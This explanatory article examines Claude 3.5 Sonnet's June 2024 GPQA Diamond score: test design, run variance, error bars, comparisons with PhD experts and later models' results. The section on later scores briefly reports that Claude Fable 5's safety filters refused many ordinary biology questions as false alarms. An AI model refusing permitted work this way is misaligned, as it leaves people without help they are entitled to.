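# Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4% on GPQA Diamond (June 2024)

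## What Anthropic reported and how the score was measured

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. The American AI company Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024. It was priced in the middle of the company's range, at $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens, and ran twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic nonetheless claimed that the model set new industry records, including one for graduate-level reasoning. It based that claim on a score of 59.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

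### GPQA and the Diamond questions

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. They came from New York University, the AI company Cohere and Anthropic, according to the blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*. They wanted questions that clever people outside the field could not answer with a search engine. They paid people who held or were pursuing a PhD to write questions in their own field, each with four options. Another expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further expert answered the new version. Three people with advanced training in other fields then tried to answer it with full web access.

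GPQA's main set has 448 questions, and Diamond is a more strictly selected subset of 198. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical document, or model card, that the company published with its previous generation of models in March 2024, says that Diamond consists of questions on which experts in the field agreed on the answer and experts from other fields failed to find it. Diamond also includes some questions on which one expert in the field made a demonstrable mistake. The experts from other fields spent more than 30 minutes on each problem.

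One of the questions appears in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the UK AI Security Institute's open version of the test. It asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of one and ten nanoseconds. The solver has to know that a short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, and calculate by how much.

Each question has four options and one right answer, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, or about 50 of the 198 questions. A candidate who knew the answers to 46% of the questions and guessed the rest would average 59.5%. This example is only a rough guide to how much luck could contribute to a score in this range, since a language model's questions are unlikely to divide so neatly into known and unknown.

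### The launch scores

The figures come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a short supplement to the March model card.

| Model | Developer | Zero-shot chain of thought | Five solved examples, majority vote (Maj@32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 53.6% | not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 50.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 48.0% | not reported |
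| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 40.4% | 46.3% |

Anthropic's comparison also included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 400B but gave no GPQA score for either. "Zero-shot" means the prompt included no solved examples, and "chain of thought" means the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option.

Seven months before the launch, language models had scored poorly on the same kind of test. With zero-shot chain of thought, the original GPT-4 scored 35.7% on Diamond, almost 24 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4%, and GPT-3.5 scored 28.1%, three points above guessing. Anthropic took both numbers from the GPQA paper. People often quote 39% for GPT-4 instead, but it reached that score on Diamond (38.8% before rounding) after seeing five solved examples, so the figure isn't comparable with the 59.4%. The 39% is also easy to confuse with GPT-4's scores on the larger main set,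 which were between 39% and 40% with or without examples.

The 67.2% score came from a test setup that uses more computation. The model saw five solved examples, then answered each question 32 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final one. Voting helps because a model's errors tend to be spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a question right on 45% of its attempts and spreads the other 55% evenly over three wrong options. A single answer scores 0.45 of a point on average, while a vote over 32 answers will nearly always score the full point. If the model picks one wrong option more often than the right one, the vote will usually select that wrong option.

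Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 50.4% to 53.3% with five examples, and then to 59.5% with a vote over 32 attempts, so voting accounted for about two thirds of the gain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic published only the score without examples or voting, 59.4%, and the score with both, 67.2%. The new model's score from single answers without examples was nearly the same as Opus's with examples and 32 attempts. The table has no OpenAI score comparable to the 67.2%, since GPT-4o's 53.6% was measured under different conditions.

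### Ten runs and shuffled options

The label "zero-shot chain of thought" omits many details of the procedure, most of which the March model card gives for the Claude 3 models. Anthropic sampled at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each next word. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time. Anthropic found "very high variance", so it ran the whole test ten times and reported the mean.

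It also shuffled the four options in every run to guard against models that favour a particular letter or position. Later work supports this precaution, at least for small models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) treats accuracy on GPQA Diamond as sensitive to the order of the options and tests each model under ten different orders. Across those orders, a tuned four-billion-parameter model scored about three points higher than its untuned base, a smaller gap than a single fixed order had suggested.

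Opus's scores varied even with majority voting. Some of its 32-answer votes came out in the low 60s and others in the mid-to-high 50s, so Anthropic averaged ten complete votes, which took more than 63,000 answers for one cell of a table. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) found similar variation in GPT-4o after asking it each question 100 times. When all 100 answers had to be right, GPT-4o did about 5 points better than guessing, a difference that was not statistically significant. When only a majority had to be right, it scored almost 18 points higher than under the stricter rule, because on many questions it was usually but not always right.

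The June addendum does not restate these details. Anthropic calls it a supplement to the March card and repeats Opus's 50.4% unchanged, which suggests that the company tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same way, with ten shuffled runs at temperature 1.

### The uncertainty from 198 questions

A score of 59.4% on 198 questions is about 118 right answers. Running the test ten times shows how the model does on those 198 questions, but not how it would do on another 198 of the same kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) suggests treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a far larger, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of the model's accuracy on that pool. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.594 × 0.406 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual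 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 53% to 66%.

The formula assumes one answer to each question, and averaging over ten runs reduces the error somewhat. Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the second part. In his worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, ten runs would cut a standard error of 3.5 points to about 2.2. The reduction appears smaller in real data. The research group Epoch AI, which runs GPQA Diamond many times for most models, gives a standard error of 2.7 points for a model that scored 51%. So 3.5 points is on the high side for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though probably not by much.

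Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 5.8 points, a little over 11 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The lead is therefore 1.2 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +16 points. Even if each score had a standard error of 2.7 points, the lead would be only 1.5 standard errors. By the original calculation, the 9-point lead over Claude 3 Opus is 1.8 standard errors, and the 19-point lead over Claude 3 Sonnet is 3.9. Anthropic's table is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at science questions than Claude 3 Sonnet, but weak evidence that it would beat GPT-4o on new questions of this kind.

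This way of reckoning throws information away, however. Both models answered the same 198 questions, and what is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. If Diamond happened to contain an unusually easy batch, both scores would have gone up together and the gap would have barely moved. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference between the models question by question and computing the standard error of those differences. Miller gives the relation as

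SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. With r at 0.5 the standard error of the lead falls from 5 points to 3.5, and the lead is worth 1.65 standard errors. It would pass 1.96 at a correlation of about 0.65.

The statistical strength of Claude's 11-question lead depends on how often the two models got different results. If they differed on only 31 questions, with Claude winning 21 and GPT-4o 10, the lead would be 2 standard errors. If they differed on 81, split 46 to 35, it would be back at 1.2. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires each model's result on every question, and the launch table has only totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing, or comparing models question by question, as general practice because it gives a more precise comparison from the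 same answers, but the companies would first have to publish those results.

### Prompts, answer formats and model versions

The two companies did not give quite the same test, though the arithmetic so far assumes they did. Anthropic took GPT-4o's 53.6% from OpenAI, which had published two scores for the model. OpenAI's *update readme and evals for gpt-4o*, a May 2024 change to its public testing code, lists both. GPT-4o scored 53.6% when the prompt opened with a system message (a standing instruction placed before the question) that told it that it was ChatGPT and gave it a date. It scored 49.9% when the message was "You are a helpful assistant". Anthropic's table uses the higher score, so on this point the comparison favored GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same with either message (49.1% and 49.3%), and both scores are slightly above the 48.0% in Anthropic's table.

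OpenAI also ran Claude 3 Opus through its own code and got 49.7% with no system message and 50.7% with one. Anthropic's 50.4% is between the two. This check is useful because it comes from a competitor and covers the procedure that Anthropic presumably used again in June, but it does not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists the 59.4% among the reported scores, with the prompt marked "unknown".

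Scores also vary between releases of the same model. The same OpenAI table lists three releases of GPT-4o, all tested with the "helpful assistant" message. The May 2024 version scored 49.9%, the August version 53.1% and the November version 46.0%. Any claim about how many points Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by therefore needs to specify the GPT-4o release and the prompt.

The score also depends on how the answer is extracted from the model's response. OpenAI's code prompts the model to finish with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter, then uses a short search pattern to find that line. If the pattern finds nothing, the model gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Epoch AI applies a similar rule, and three weak models scored between 13% and 15%, well below blind guessing, because they did not follow the format. Capable models lose far fewer points this way, but they can still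 lose some, and OpenAI notes beside its own GPQA column that it had adjusted the search pattern.

The size of these effects depends on the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four widely used versions of the test and found different wording in each, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It also tested various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, whose average ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. It adds that prompts used to matter more than they do for recent reasoning models. *Prompting Science Report 1* suggests one reason why totals can look steadier than they are. It asked each question 100 times and found that a polite or commanding tone changed GPT-4o's results considerably on particular questions, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the total.

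### Epoch AI's own runs

The best way to avoid differences in procedure is to have one outsider test all the models in the same way. Epoch AI began publishing such results for GPQA Diamond in November 2024. It uses zero-shot chain of thought with an empty system message and each model's default temperature, and it averages 16 runs for most models. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists the model at 54%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 46% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

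Epoch's results rank the models in the same order as Anthropic's table, and Claude's lead over GPT-4o is nearly the same, at 5 points instead of 5.8. A favourable prompt is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's first place in Anthropic's table. But the test is small, and Epoch used the same 198 questions, so its results can't rule out that those questions happened to suit Claude.

Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than 5 points below Anthropic's. Both used the same questions, and if Anthropic did average ten runs, random variation between runs explains a point or two at most. A later Epoch study is relevant to whether Anthropic inflated its score. It compared the scores that developers had reported for eight leading models, one from each company, with Epoch's own results. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the eight reported scores were lower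 than Epoch's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch also looked for signs that developers had passed off majority votes as single answers and found none.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among the eight models; Anthropic's entry was the later Opus 4.1, with 74.9% reported and 73.2% measured. The test was also lenient, because it judged gaps against Epoch's standard error, which includes variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same questions. With a standard error of 3 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 5.4 points would have passed, at 1.8 standard errors, although it is nearly twice the largest gap Epoch found. The October 2024 upgrade of the model, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch measured 55%, would not have passed. Epoch AI attributes that discrepancy to differences in settings but says it cannot tell which ones, because those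 who report benchmark scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. The same explanation probably holds for the June score. If so, 59.4% and 54% would both be legitimate results for the same model, and a comparison with an outside standard, such as the accuracy of human experts, would shift by about five points depending on which score is used, even before accounting for statistical error.

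## Whether the model had reached the level of PhD experts

Anthropic reported two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.4% for single answers and 67.2% for majority vote. The best-known human result on GPQA falls between them: experts in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. The day after the launch, a commentator took the higher score to mean that the model had passed the experts. In September, OpenAI claimed that milestone for one of its own models.

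### The rival claims

Alan D. Thompson (2024), in his AI newsletter *The Memo*, wrote that a language model had "breached the 65% mark" for the first time. He compared the model's 67.2% with 65% for PhDs working in their own specialism and 34% for "regular" PhDs, noting that the model's score came from five solved examples and a vote among 32 answers. One argument for his reading is that the model and the vote can be treated as a single system, because voting needs no answer key or human help and any customer could have reproduced it. At $15 per million output tokens, 32 answers of 500 tokens each cost 24 cents, far less than paying a specialist for half an hour.

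OpenAI made a rival claim about o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to surpass them. If that is correct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not surpassed them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article that Human Progress excerpts. This comparison is strong in that the experts and o1 answered the same 198 questions.

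Others doubt that beating such an average shows expert ability, let alone superhuman ability. A post on a chemistry blog, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), points out that biologists aren't expected to do well on physics questions, so beating them at physics shows no more about a model than beating a Python expert at Java would. The post adds that three experts together should get everything right, so no score on the test could be superhuman. OpenAI also cautioned that o1's result did not mean the model was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve.

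### The human scores

The two companies and their commentators drew on several human results, which cover different people and different questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) restates the three results from the original GPQA study. The 81% figure comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

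| People | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with or pursuing a PhD in the question's field | All that GPQA's creators collected, before filtering | 65% |
| The same experts, discounting mistakes they recognised | The same | 74% |
| Skilled people from other fields, with web access | The same | 34% |
| OpenAI's recruits, all with PhDs | Diamond | just under 70% |
| GPQA's original expert validators | Diamond | about 81% |
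| Graduate-level experts, in Anthropic's summary | Diamond | 60–80% |

The 74% is the 65% adjusted for mistakes the experts acknowledged. GPQA's creators read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert had described making a mistake. Experts disagreed with the writer 35% of the time, and a quarter of that is about 9 points, which brings 65% up to 74%.

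In March 2024, Anthropic gave its range for expert accuracy and wrote that Claude 3 Opus, at around 50%, fell "somewhat short" of experts. It cited the GPQA paper, so the range probably reflects that paper's expert scores of 65% and 81%.

People often quote OpenAI's figure as 69.7% and tend to credit it to the wrong study. Inspect Evals attributes it to the GPQA paper, but the chemistry blogger looked for it there and could not find it. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) added to the confusion by mentioning an "expert baseline of 70%" in a sentence about GPQA's release in November 2023. OpenAI didn't announce the results of its own recruits until ten months after that release.

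### One answer against 32

Thompson's claim depends on the vote. With single answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5.6 points below the 65%, or 11 points below if Epoch AI's measurement of 54% is more accurate. OpenAI's claim holds with or without a vote, because o1's reported scores were 77.3% for single answers and 78.0% for a vote over 64, both higher than the recruits' score.

Each GPQA expert answered a question once, and a careless slip counted as an error. Voting over a model's 32 answers removes many of its slips. One way to treat both sides alike would be to let the experts vote as well. If three experts each have a 65% chance of getting a question right, and their errors are independent, at least two will be right 72% of the time (0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35). With five experts, the majority will be right 76% of the time. Real experts would gain less from voting, because they tend to get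 the same questions wrong. The comparison would also be imperfect because 32 answers from one model are more like one person's repeated attempts than the votes of a panel.

The experts' 74% is another possible comparison for the model's 67.2% with voting, since both scores correct for slips. That comparison favours the experts, because they recognised their mistakes in hindsight, while a vote uses only the model's own answers. A fair human equivalent of the 67.2% is probably between 65% and 74%. If so, voting brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the experts' range, but the result does not show that it passed them.

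The five solved examples are a smaller advantage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people and models under the same conditions, including the same instructions, solved examples, response format and tools. GPQA's experts had a different task from the model's, because they reviewed the questions as well as answering them.

### How the choice of questions affects the experts' score

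Thompson also compared a model's score on Diamond with experts' score on a wider set of questions. Diamond's creators chose its questions partly by whether experts had answered them correctly, so it is hard to infer experts' scores on one set from their scores on the other.

Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Two validators try 1,000 questions, and both are right on about 420 of them (0.65² × 1,000). If the creators keep only those 420, the validators' score on the new set is 100%. A third expert who takes the same set will still score about 65%, because the questions the validators happened to get right are no easier than the rest.

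Because real questions vary in difficulty, keeping only those that both expert validators answered correctly makes the set easier. Suppose experts have a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. Both validators will be right on 81% of the easier questions but only 16% of the harder ones, so the easier ones will make up about 84% of the selected set. A third expert would then score about 82%. Diamond's other filter works against this effect, since it removes questions that most outsiders could answer, and many of those would be easy for experts too. Arithmetic can't settle how well new experts would do on Diamond, which requires testing them, as OpenAI did.

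The 81% is a poor substitute for such a test, because it comes from the people whose answers helped choose the questions. If Diamond included only questions that both experts answered correctly, their score would be 100%. It is lower because Diamond also includes some questions on which one expert made a demonstrable mistake. If both experts' answers count equally on each question, a score of 81% means that one of the two was wrong on about 74 of the 198 questions. If the creators had included fewer such questions, the experts' score would have been higher, even though the experts were no better.

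This baseline also changes the date when a model first outscored the experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses 81.2% and names OpenAI's o3, in late 2024, as the first to do so. Thompson used the original 65% and dated it to June 2024, and OpenAI used the score of experts it had recruited and dated it to September.

Thompson's 65% is probably too low a threshold for Diamond, because it comes from a set that included questions on which the experts disagreed, and the creators left those out of Diamond. Removing them should raise experts' scores, but GPT-4 scored about the same on Diamond as on the main set. OpenAI's figure is the best match in principle, since it comes from new people answering the Diamond questions.

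### How OpenAI tested its experts

OpenAI disclosed very little about this test. Its announcement describes the recruits in one sentence, as experts with PhDs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard published the following year, lists what a developer should disclose when it compares a model with people, and much of that is missing from OpenAI's account. The standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, so OpenAI broke no rule by omitting these details, but readers would need the same information to judge its claim about o1.

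| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI's announcement gives |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | Nothing |
| Qualifications and fields | PhDs, with no breakdown by field |
| Method of recruitment | Nothing |
| Margin of error on the human score | Nothing |
| Differences between the human and model tests | Nothing |
| Time allowed and resources available | Nothing |
| Incentives, and time spent on a typical question | Nothing |

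A small group of participants gives a noisy average. If one recruit answered each question, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be 3.3 points, for a 95% interval of about 63% to 76%. Differences between people add to this error. If PhDs' true abilities on the test have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average ability of ten recruits will typically differ from the average for all PhDs by about 3 points. Time and pay could also shift the score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation can produce an artificially low baseline, which would have made o1 look better by comparison.

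The announcement also doesn't say whether the recruits answered questions outside their own fields. The chemistry blogger assumes that they did, and estimates that they scored about 55% on those questions if they got everything in their own third of the test right. But the recruits probably answered mainly in their own fields, unless they were much better at neighbouring sciences than the people GPQA's creators tested. OpenAI's subject scores for its models are consistent with a Diamond set of about 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions, so chemists would have the most questions in their own field. If the recruits were all chemists, got every chemistry question right and scored 34% on the rest, as GPQA's outsiders did, their total would be only 65%. A more mixed group would do worse. If the recruits did answer mainly in their own fields, just under 70% is a tougher standard than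 the blog post suggests.

Gaps like these are common. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for human performance only if the benchmark's documentation explains how its makers measured it, and two-thirds for a figure alone. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three. The proposal *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks developers to state which humans they tested, under what conditions, and how comparable those conditions were with the model's.

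### Which comparisons the model passes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat the skilled outsiders, scoring 59.4% to their 34%, even though they could search the web and Diamond leaves out many of the questions they had answered correctly. Thompson's label of "regular" PhDs makes it easy to miss the impressive part of this result, that the model did far better than highly trained people working outside their own subject.

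The model scored below experts in every comparison. Its 59.4% is lower than the original 65% and just under Anthropic's range of 60–80%. It also answered about 20 fewer questions correctly than the experts OpenAI recruited, a gap of roughly 2 standard errors if each question had one human answer and the two scores are independent.

The model's 67.2% with voting beats 65% by the equivalent of about four questions, but the two scores come from different question sets. It trails OpenAI's recruits by about five questions, a gap that chance could easily explain. Thompson's claim that the model had passed the experts is therefore unproven, though with voting it may have been level with them. OpenAI's claim for o1 is better supported but still not secure, because o1's lead of almost 8 points over the recruits is about 1.7 standard errors by the same rough method.

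Even a score well above the experts' would not have shown that a model could do their job. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA but only 25% on a set of research tasks written by PhD scientists. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks were designed, because they are graded more strictly than a multiple-choice test and OpenAI had discarded some that its models could already solve. But the gap is still large enough to suggest that a high GPQA score is weak evidence of research expertise.

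A modest human study could settle the narrower question of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched experts on Diamond. It would need specialists who had no part in writing or checking GPQA. Each would answer questions only in their own field, with the same answer options and tools as the model and a bonus for right answers. Five specialists per question would give 990 answers, which would take about 495 hours at half an hour each. The standard error of their average score on these questions would be about 1.5 points, before allowing for differences in ability between specialists.

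The same data would allow a fair comparison with each of Anthropic's scores. The researchers could compare the specialists' average with the 59.4% and their majority answers with the 67.2%, although a panel differs from one model's repeated attempts. They should also publish every person's answers, as *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends for tests of language understanding. Readers could then compare the model with the best specialists as well as the average one, and see which questions the people and the model answered differently.

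## How later models passed the score

On 12 September 2024, twelve weeks after Anthropic published the 59.4%, OpenAI reported single-answer scores of 73.3% for o1-preview, which customers could use that day, and 77.3% for the full o1, which followed in December. o1-preview led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.9 points, or about 3 standard errors, a much clearer lead than Claude's over GPT-4o.

Models without o1's kind of training improved less that autumn. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 lists Google's September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 59.1%, less than one question behind the June model. It lists Anthropic's own upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 65.0%, a gain of 5.6 points, or about 11 questions, with both versions tested using zero-shot chain of thought. Epoch AI's runs show a gain of only one point, so GPQA Diamond gives little evidence that the October version was better at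 science.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later scores were measured and reported in different ways. Google's model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) uses the scores rival developers reported for their own models, and lists single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores separately. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives each model's best score across several reasoning-time settings. Two testing companies run the models themselves. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* uses prompts with and without five solved examples, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports some models at more than one reasoning setting.

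| Release | Model | Score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | Anthropic's figure, listed by Google; single attempt, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | Google; single attempt |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.7% | OpenAI's figure; Epoch AI measured 84.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | OpenAI; conditions not stated |
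| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI; best of several reasoning settings |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis; "xhigh" reasoning setting |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises to 84.8% with multiple attempts, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-attempt score. Epoch AI's highest recorded result for any model is 97%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers the company's most capable general release as of late 2026, has no GPQA row in its comparison table.

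Scores for the Fable models are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's safety filters divert many biology questions to another model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on Vals AI's test when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. Counting the refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56%, so about 75 of the roughly 184 right answers came from Opus 4.8. The stricter count puts Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only because it refused some questions. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology filters to reduce false alarms, though Fable 5.2 still diverts many biology questions.

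### What changed with o1

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote out a chain of thought before answering. For o1, OpenAI changed how the model learned to produce one, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed. The announcement does not describe the rewards or the training problems.

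OpenAI also had o1 use more computation on each answer. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI charted both trends on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the computation, so the later gains took far more computation than the early ones. It published no such chart for GPQA.

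Many later models can work with or without a long reasoning stage, which helps separate the effect of long answers from that of better training. In Vals AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% without long reasoning and 75.3% with it, but with it used about 8 times as many tokens and took about 17 times as long per question. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, went from 79.6% to 85.9%. These gains of 6 to 8 points are far smaller than the 26.7 points between GPT-4o and o1. Even without long reasoning, Opus 4.5 beat o1, which scored 73.2% in the same tests, and it used 1,960 tokens per question, not many more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,570. Long answers therefore explain only part of the progress since June 2024. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since training a model to reason at length may improve its short answers too.

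When OpenAI took the most frequent of 64 answers to each question, GPT-4o's score rose by 5.5 points, from 50.6% to 56.1%, but o1's rose by only 0.7. This method corrects only errors that vary between attempts, so o1 probably kept choosing the same wrong option on most of the questions it still missed.

OpenAI's figure for o1-preview seems to contradict this but is probably a mistake. It shows a 5-point gain from voting, from 73.3% to 78.3%. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, o1-preview's voting scores combine to 74.2%, a gain of only 0.9 points. The same calculation gives GPT-4o's published total exactly and o1's to within 0.3 points.

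### Gains by subject

OpenAI also published scores for each science.

| Subject | Questions (estimated) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, vote over 64 | o1 | Gain from GPT-4o to o1, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |

GPT-4o scored almost the same in physics and biology, but o1 improved on it by more than four times as much in physics. A plausible explanation is that long reasoning helps more with calculation than with recall. A model can check a derivation line by line, but more reasoning is unlikely to supply a fact it doesn't know, such as what a particular protein does. GPT-4o's voting scores fit this explanation. Voting added 9.1 points in physics but only 2.8 in chemistry and 1.6 in biology, as expected if many of the physics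 errors were slips in calculation. Even with voting, GPT-4o was still 24 points behind o1 in physics, so o1 did more than avoid random slips.

The biology result is too uncertain to support this argument much. A gain of 7.6 points on 19 questions is between one and two questions, and its standard error is about 15 points if the two models' scores are independent. Under the same assumption, the physics gain differs from the biology gain by about 1.6 standard errors and from the chemistry gain by less than one.

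The subject of a question is a poor guide to the skill it requires. The solved examples in Vals AI's prompt include a biology problem about how many people carry a recessive gene if one person in 400 has the disease it causes, which is mostly arithmetic. A chemistry example tests knowledge of laboratory slang, namely what it means for two compounds to be "on top of each other". OpenAI also doesn't say how o1's underlying model and training data differed from GPT-4o's, so o1's advantage may simply come from greater knowledge. A better test would be to sort the 198 questions by whether they need calculation, then run one model on them with its long reasoning stage on and off.

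### The dispute over computation per answer

Anthropic left o1 out of its October 2024 tables, explaining in a footnote that the o1 models "depend on extensive pre-response computation time", which made comparison difficult and put it outside the document's scope. Without o1, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest GPQA score in the table, at 65.0%, but that was 8 points below o1-preview's score.

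There is a good case for comparing models at similar cost, because customers pay for each answer and wait for it, and a developer can often raise a score just by buying more computation. In Vals AI's tests, o1 took 40 seconds and 5,010 tokens per question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7 seconds and 1,570 tokens. (Vals AI calls its version "latest", so it probably tested the October upgrade, which scored 59.3%.) Each o1 token also cost four to five times as much as a Claude token. An o1 answer cost at least three times as much as Claude's, even if all of o1's tokens are priced at its lower input rate and all of Claude's at its higher output rate.

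The argument for comparing the best available results is that they show whether AI can answer hard science questions at all. For that purpose, a right answer counts even if it is slow and expensive. And o1 was not very expensive, since 5,010 tokens cost at most 30 cents at OpenAI's prices. Anthropic had also reported scores that used extra computation. Its June table included a score from a vote over 32 answers, and the October tables that omitted o1 gave AIME scores from a vote over 64. Anthropic did label those scores and set them beside GPT-4o's score from a vote of the same size.

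Extra computation helped a model trained to use it much more than it helped a model that just answered repeatedly. The 32 answers behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 67.2% would cost about 24 cents at 500 output tokens each, close to the maximum of 30 cents for one o1 answer. Vals AI's score for o1, 73.2%, is 6 points higher, although chance could explain a gap of that size. The comparison with GPT-4o is stronger evidence. At the length Vals AI measured, 64 GPT-4o answers would use about 22 times as many tokens as one o1 answer, yet GPT-4o still scored 17 points lower than o1 when its answer was chosen by a 64-answer vote.

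Anthropic itself adopted long reasoning four months later, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By 2026, later models had passed 59.4% whichever rule was used, because some did so at lower cost. Ling 3.0 Flash scored 84.9% in Vals AI's tests for about a third of a cent per question, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tokens would cost even if all were billed at its input rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 93.9% and took under 9 seconds per question. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* lists 58.6% for E4B, a model small enough to run offline on a phone. That is less than two questions below the June 2024 score.

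### The model's rank in hindsight

A model can fall behind on GPQA Diamond without falling behind in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so models can be compared even after they reach the ceiling of a single test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of 60 tracked models on Epoch AI's index at its release. By December 2026 it ranked 164th of 248, tied with xAI's Grok-2 and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its score is 130, and the best model's is 173. Ranks fall quickly because Epoch keeps adding models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* shows that model falling from 2nd of 151 to 44th of 242 in about a year.

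Claude 3.5 Sonnet led only narrowly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 128.8, with a 90% interval that reaches 130.7, so the two may have been level. The lead lasted twelve weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, which scored 136.6. The original GPT-4 had led for about a year, and Epoch AI ranks o1's lead of just over three months second longest. Ten models took first place between March 2025 and April 2026, and none kept it for more than 61 days.

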